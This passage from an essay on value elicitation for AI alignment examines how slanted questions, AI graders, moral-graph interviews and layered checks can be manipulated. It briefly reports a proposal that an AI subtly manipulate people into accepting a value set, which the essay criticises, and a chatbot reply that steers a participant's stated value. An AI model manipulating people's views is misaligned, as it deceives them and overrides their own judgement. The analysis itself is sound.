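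The scheme is also open to manipulation. A person may hold the meta-preference "if I hear a convincing argument, I want to accept it", which would allow the long persuasive material that Armstrong wanted to exclude. He would therefore accept such conditions only when a short piece of information can satisfy them. People may also reject any set of values that an AI presents as theirs, just because it comes from an AI. Armstrong suggests involving them in building the set. He also raises the possibility that the AI should subtly manipulate them into accepting the result if it is safe. That would defeat the purpose of asking about meta-preferences, since most people presumably have one against manipulation.

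### Screening questions before anyone answers

Survey researchers often pretest their questions on a small group before the main survey. They may also hold cognitive interviews, in which they ask people how they understood the questions, and then decide which ones to rewrite.

These methods are good at catching confusion. *Aligned with who? Results of surveying 1,000 US participants* (Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn, 2023) summarises a survey about whose values should guide powerful AI systems. Before the survey, the researchers ran five trials in which people had to give examples of what the AI could and could not do. In each of the first four, the answers showed that people had misunderstood the description of the AI, so the researchers rewrote it.

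But a slanted question can be clear. Respondents presumably understood the leading questions that Ipsos took from *Yes, Prime Minister*. A more direct test is to give two groups different wordings and compare their answers, but this takes far more people than cognitive interviews. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 55 percent, researchers need about 390 people for each wording.

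An easier option is to have someone other than the questioner check the questions for slant. Two readers with opposing interests would probably notice more than two who share the questioner's assumptions.

An AI could screen far more questions than people can. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a study of whether framing changes AI systems' decisions. The researchers collected 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting social roles. AI models rewrote these to emphasise a particular value, to stress short-term or long-term effects, or to make them more vivid. GPT-4.1 mini then graded each rewrite from 1 to 5 on whether it kept the facts, whether the intended framing was noticeable, whether it avoided open advocacy and whether it read naturally.

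Three researchers with backgrounds in linguistics and discourse analysis also graded texts on these criteria. The rank correlation between their grades and the model's, where 1 means the same ordering, was 0.81 for naturalness, 0.77 for noticeable framing, 0.75 for avoiding advocacy and 0.62 for keeping the facts. The model's grades differed from the human average by about a quarter of a point. However, the average grades were all above 4.2, so a model that gave every text the same high grade might not have done much worse.

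The correlation was weakest for keeping the facts, the criterion that matters most here because changing the facts changes the question. One moral dilemma got full marks even though its rewrite seems to change the facts. In the original, sacrificing a child would stop a disaster that "might" end civilisation, and other ways of stopping it are never ruled out. In the new version, the disaster is "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice is "the one action" that will prevent it.

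Survey researchers could still borrow most of the grading criteria and the practice of checking an AI grader against human readers. The comparison with plain paraphrases is also useful. Across three AI models, texts that emphasised a value changed 36 to 47 percent of decisions on average, while paraphrases with no intended slant changed 18 to 22 percent. A survey needs the same kind of comparison to separate the effect of slant from ordinary instability. The percentages don't apply to people, because they describe AI models' decisions.

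The results also don't show that an AI can find slanted questions. The grader had been told which framing to look for and to accept emphasis in one direction. A screener would have to find and reject slant without being told what to look for. Hwang and colleagues measured how closely the grades matched, not what share of slanted questions a model would catch. A screener may also be susceptible to the slant in what it reads. When Hwang and colleagues tried simple ways of making models resist framing, including instructions in the prompt, the models became more sensitive to it.

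### Asking in advance which influences to allow

Before starting, a questioner can ask people which influences on their views they would accept. Anna might welcome new survival figures and arguments from both sides, but not photographs of the patients. If someone shows her a photograph anyway, the hospital uses the answers she gave before seeing it. Anna makes her list before she knows where the questions will lead, so she can't adjust it to protect a conclusion. An outsider can check whether the hospital followed the list.

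But people may not know what would change their minds. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2022) asked about 1,000 American workers when they would change their moral beliefs. A substantial share said they would keep their beliefs even if they changed their mind about a relevant fact, such as whether a fetus is conscious. They may be right, since people have other reasons for their views on abortion, or they may underestimate how much the new fact would affect them. The survey can't show which, because respondents only imagined the change.

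The same influence may also affect people differently. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports preregistered experiments on how language models influence moral inclinations. The researchers think the effect probably depends on people's characteristics, but they did not examine which ones matter. If they are right, a standard list of permitted influences would protect some people better than others.

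A broad permission does little to reduce the danger. Anna would probably agree to receive "relevant information", but Hackenburg and colleagues found that people can barely tell when a persuader's claims are false. A narrower permission, such as "figures that both the hospital and a patients' group have approved", would be safer but would take more work. If Anna forbids all influence, the hospital can't correct her factual mistakes.

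### Asking for the value behind an opinion

In moral graph elicitation, people describe the values behind their opinions and then judge which values are wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested it on 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and said what the reply should take into account. The procedure has four steps:

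1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what the person pays attention to when making such choices. If the person answers with a slogan, the chatbot may ask about their own experience or about someone they admire.
2. The chatbot summarises the answers on a "values card", leaving out anything that matters only as a means to an end. Software merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the character became wiser.
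4. If a majority agrees, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, then gives a high score to values that have arrows from other high-scoring values.

The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the method is harder to manipulate than a poll. People can pick up a slogan from a rousing speech, they reason, but must have lived by a value to know what to pay attention to. As evidence, they report that people whose first answer sounded ideological were just as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

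This is weak evidence of resistance to manipulation, because someone the chatbot had steered might also feel well represented. Nobody in the trial set out to manipulate the result, and Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning participants.

The interview can steer people. One participant first wrote that abortion is murder. She later said she would once have had an abortion herself, but her faith had matured and she had changed her mind. The chatbot replied that she seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection", a generalisation she had not made. By *SparkMe*'s criteria, this reply was leading. The highest-ranked value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues see this value as less ideological than the original answer. But the participant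 had said that abortion is wrong, and the value seems to leave the choice to the girl, so the process may have replaced the participant's view instead of uncovering the reason for it.

In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues write that 89 percent of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. In the main text, 89 percent is the share who thought their value's position in the graph was fair. These are different claims, since someone can accept a vote as fair and still disagree with the result.

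The stories are even easier to slant. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. As a test, GPT-4 could write each story in both directions. If most readers say the character became wiser either way, they are responding to the story rather than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that the graph had only one small cycle, but each value was linked to only two or three others on average, so there were few opportunities for cycles. PageRank makes a single slanted story more dangerous, because an arrow from a popular value can pass on much of that value's score.

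It is also unclear how well a chatbot's summary captures a person's values. In the trial, 89.1 percent felt well represented, but they did not compare their card with a summary made in another way. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people compared two charts of their values without knowing where each came from. Three quarters preferred the chart based on a standard questionnaire to the one an AI had inferred from casual conversations. An interview designed to bring out values may work better than casual conversation, though in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, an AI given the transcript of a long interview of this kind predicted people's value-laden decisions no better than if it had always guessed the majority answer.

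The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, had already listed robustness to manipulation among the method's advantages in *OpenAI x DFT*, its first report on the trial. It later sought funding on the platform Manifund to train a model on a moral graph. The institute's *Research Applications* page lists a larger graph and a trained model as funded and in progress, along with a draft paper comparing the method with RLHF and other approaches. The results do not appear to be public. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) repeats the claim that the method filters out ideological slogans, but filtering slogans is much easier than resisting someone trying to exploit the interview or the stories.

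### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about abortion may still agree on how society should settle the question, for example by a vote or a debate. An AI could then aim for the result of that procedure instead of adopting one side's answer.

The workers whom Hobbhahn and colleagues surveyed disagreed strongly about abortion but generally approved of such procedures. They approved even more when the question described a well-intentioned future society, and still approved when the procedure reached the opposite of their own view. But the question about the future society was slanted. It described people who are much smarter than anyone today, consider all perspectives and want the best possible solution, so it was hard to imagine them deciding badly.

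Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to weaken this support in a follow-up survey (2022). Support changed little when they reversed the order of the answer options or asked how good the result was instead of whether people agreed. But it fell when the procedure produced the opposite of people's views on abortion, when the decision-makers had different political or moral views, and when the question mentioned that people have flaws. Support was also much lower when benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of benevolent future humans, although the question described both as having the same virtues.

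Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people judge a procedure partly by its outcome and by who runs it. This is reasonable, but it means that agreement on a procedure may weaken once people learn they have lost. The surveys measured only attitudes, so they can't show whether people would accept a real decision against them.

In the survey summarised by *Aligned with who?*, the least popular option was to let the company that built an AI decide its instructions. The most popular was to have the AI consider many possible outcomes and choose what it believes is best for society. The wording may explain part of this difference, because only the more popular one mentions a good outcome.

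### The higher-level questions have frames too

All five proposals depend on a further question, which someone can also slant.

| Proposal | Higher-level question | A way to slant it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-preferences | Which of your concerns should count for more? | Call one of them "loyalty" |
| Screening | Is this question neutral? | Tell the reader which kinds of emphasis to accept |
| Advance permission | Which influences would you accept? | Call persuasion "information" |
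| Moral graph | Did this person become wiser? | Tell a one-sided story |
| Reflection procedure | Should this procedure decide? | Describe the decision-makers as wise, or mention their flaws |

Checking the higher-level question requires another question above it, and so on without end. How much this matters depends on how strongly each level affects the one below. Suppose slanting a question shifts the answer by 20 points, and each level passes on a quarter of any shift to the level below. A slant one level up then moves Anna's final rating by 5 points, one two levels up by 1.25, and one three levels up by about 0.3. The hospital could safely ignore the higher levels unless her decision was very close. But if each level passes on the whole shift, adding levels does not reduce the problem.

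### What extra checks add

The questioner can also add several checks at the same level. If each check independently catches 70 percent of slanted questions, three checks together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

Real checks often share blind spots. Three copies of the same AI model, for example, may overlook the same kinds of slant. Suppose one slanted question in ten escapes every check. To catch 70 percent overall, each check must then catch 77.8 percent of the others. Three checks together miss 1.1 percent of those others, so they catch

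1 − (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³) = 89 percent

| Number of checks | Independent | One slant in ten escapes all checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 89.8% |

With the blind spot, 11 percent of slanted questions get past three checks instead of 2.7 percent, and no number of similar checks can catch more than 90 percent. A different kind of third check helps much more. Comparing the answers to two wordings, for example, doesn't rely on a reader noticing the slant. If this comparison catches 70 percent of whatever the first two checks miss, including the hidden slants, the three together catch about 96 percent.

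These figures hold only if slants occur by accident. A questioner who wants a particular answer will look for the blind spot, and far more than one slant in ten may then go undetected. Even without a blind spot, a questioner can keep submitting new drafts until one gets through. If each draft has a 2.7 percent chance, 50 drafts give a 75 percent chance that at least one will pass, and an AI can easily write 50. The screeners should therefore limit the number of drafts and keep a record of rejected ones.

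More checks also reject more fair questions. If each check wrongly rejects 10 percent of fair questions, three independent checks together reject about 27 percent. If the screeners more readily reject questions that favour one side, the screening itself creates a slant.

### Where to stop

One reason to stop after a level or two is that people have less settled views at higher levels. Anna probably has an opinion about kidney patients, but few people have thought about how to combine preferences, so answers to that question are more likely to be non-attitudes. Armstrong avoids most endless chains by starting from default rules and letting each meta-preference refer only to those below it.

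He also argues against continuing until a person's preferences and meta-preferences fully agree, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Very simple preferences reach it most easily, so people may lose things they care about in the process. He adds that if people with very different starting views all reach the same views, the process has discarded much of what made them different.

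The argument for continuing is that whoever sets the top level influences everything below it, and if the stopping point is permanent, a manipulator knows which level to target. Some critics of Armstrong's scheme also worry that an AI would fix people's values before anyone knows how to judge such questions. If there are moral truths, people's current meta-preferences may lead away from those truths. These critics would prefer to first make progress on how to do philosophy, and perhaps teach it to AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

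The hospital can stop adding levels for now without making the top one permanent. It can publish the questions at every level, reword the top question and see whether the choice of patient changes. If the choice stays the same, another level is unlikely to be worth Anna's time. If it changes, her answers don't determine which patient to choose, and someone accountable has to make that decision openly.
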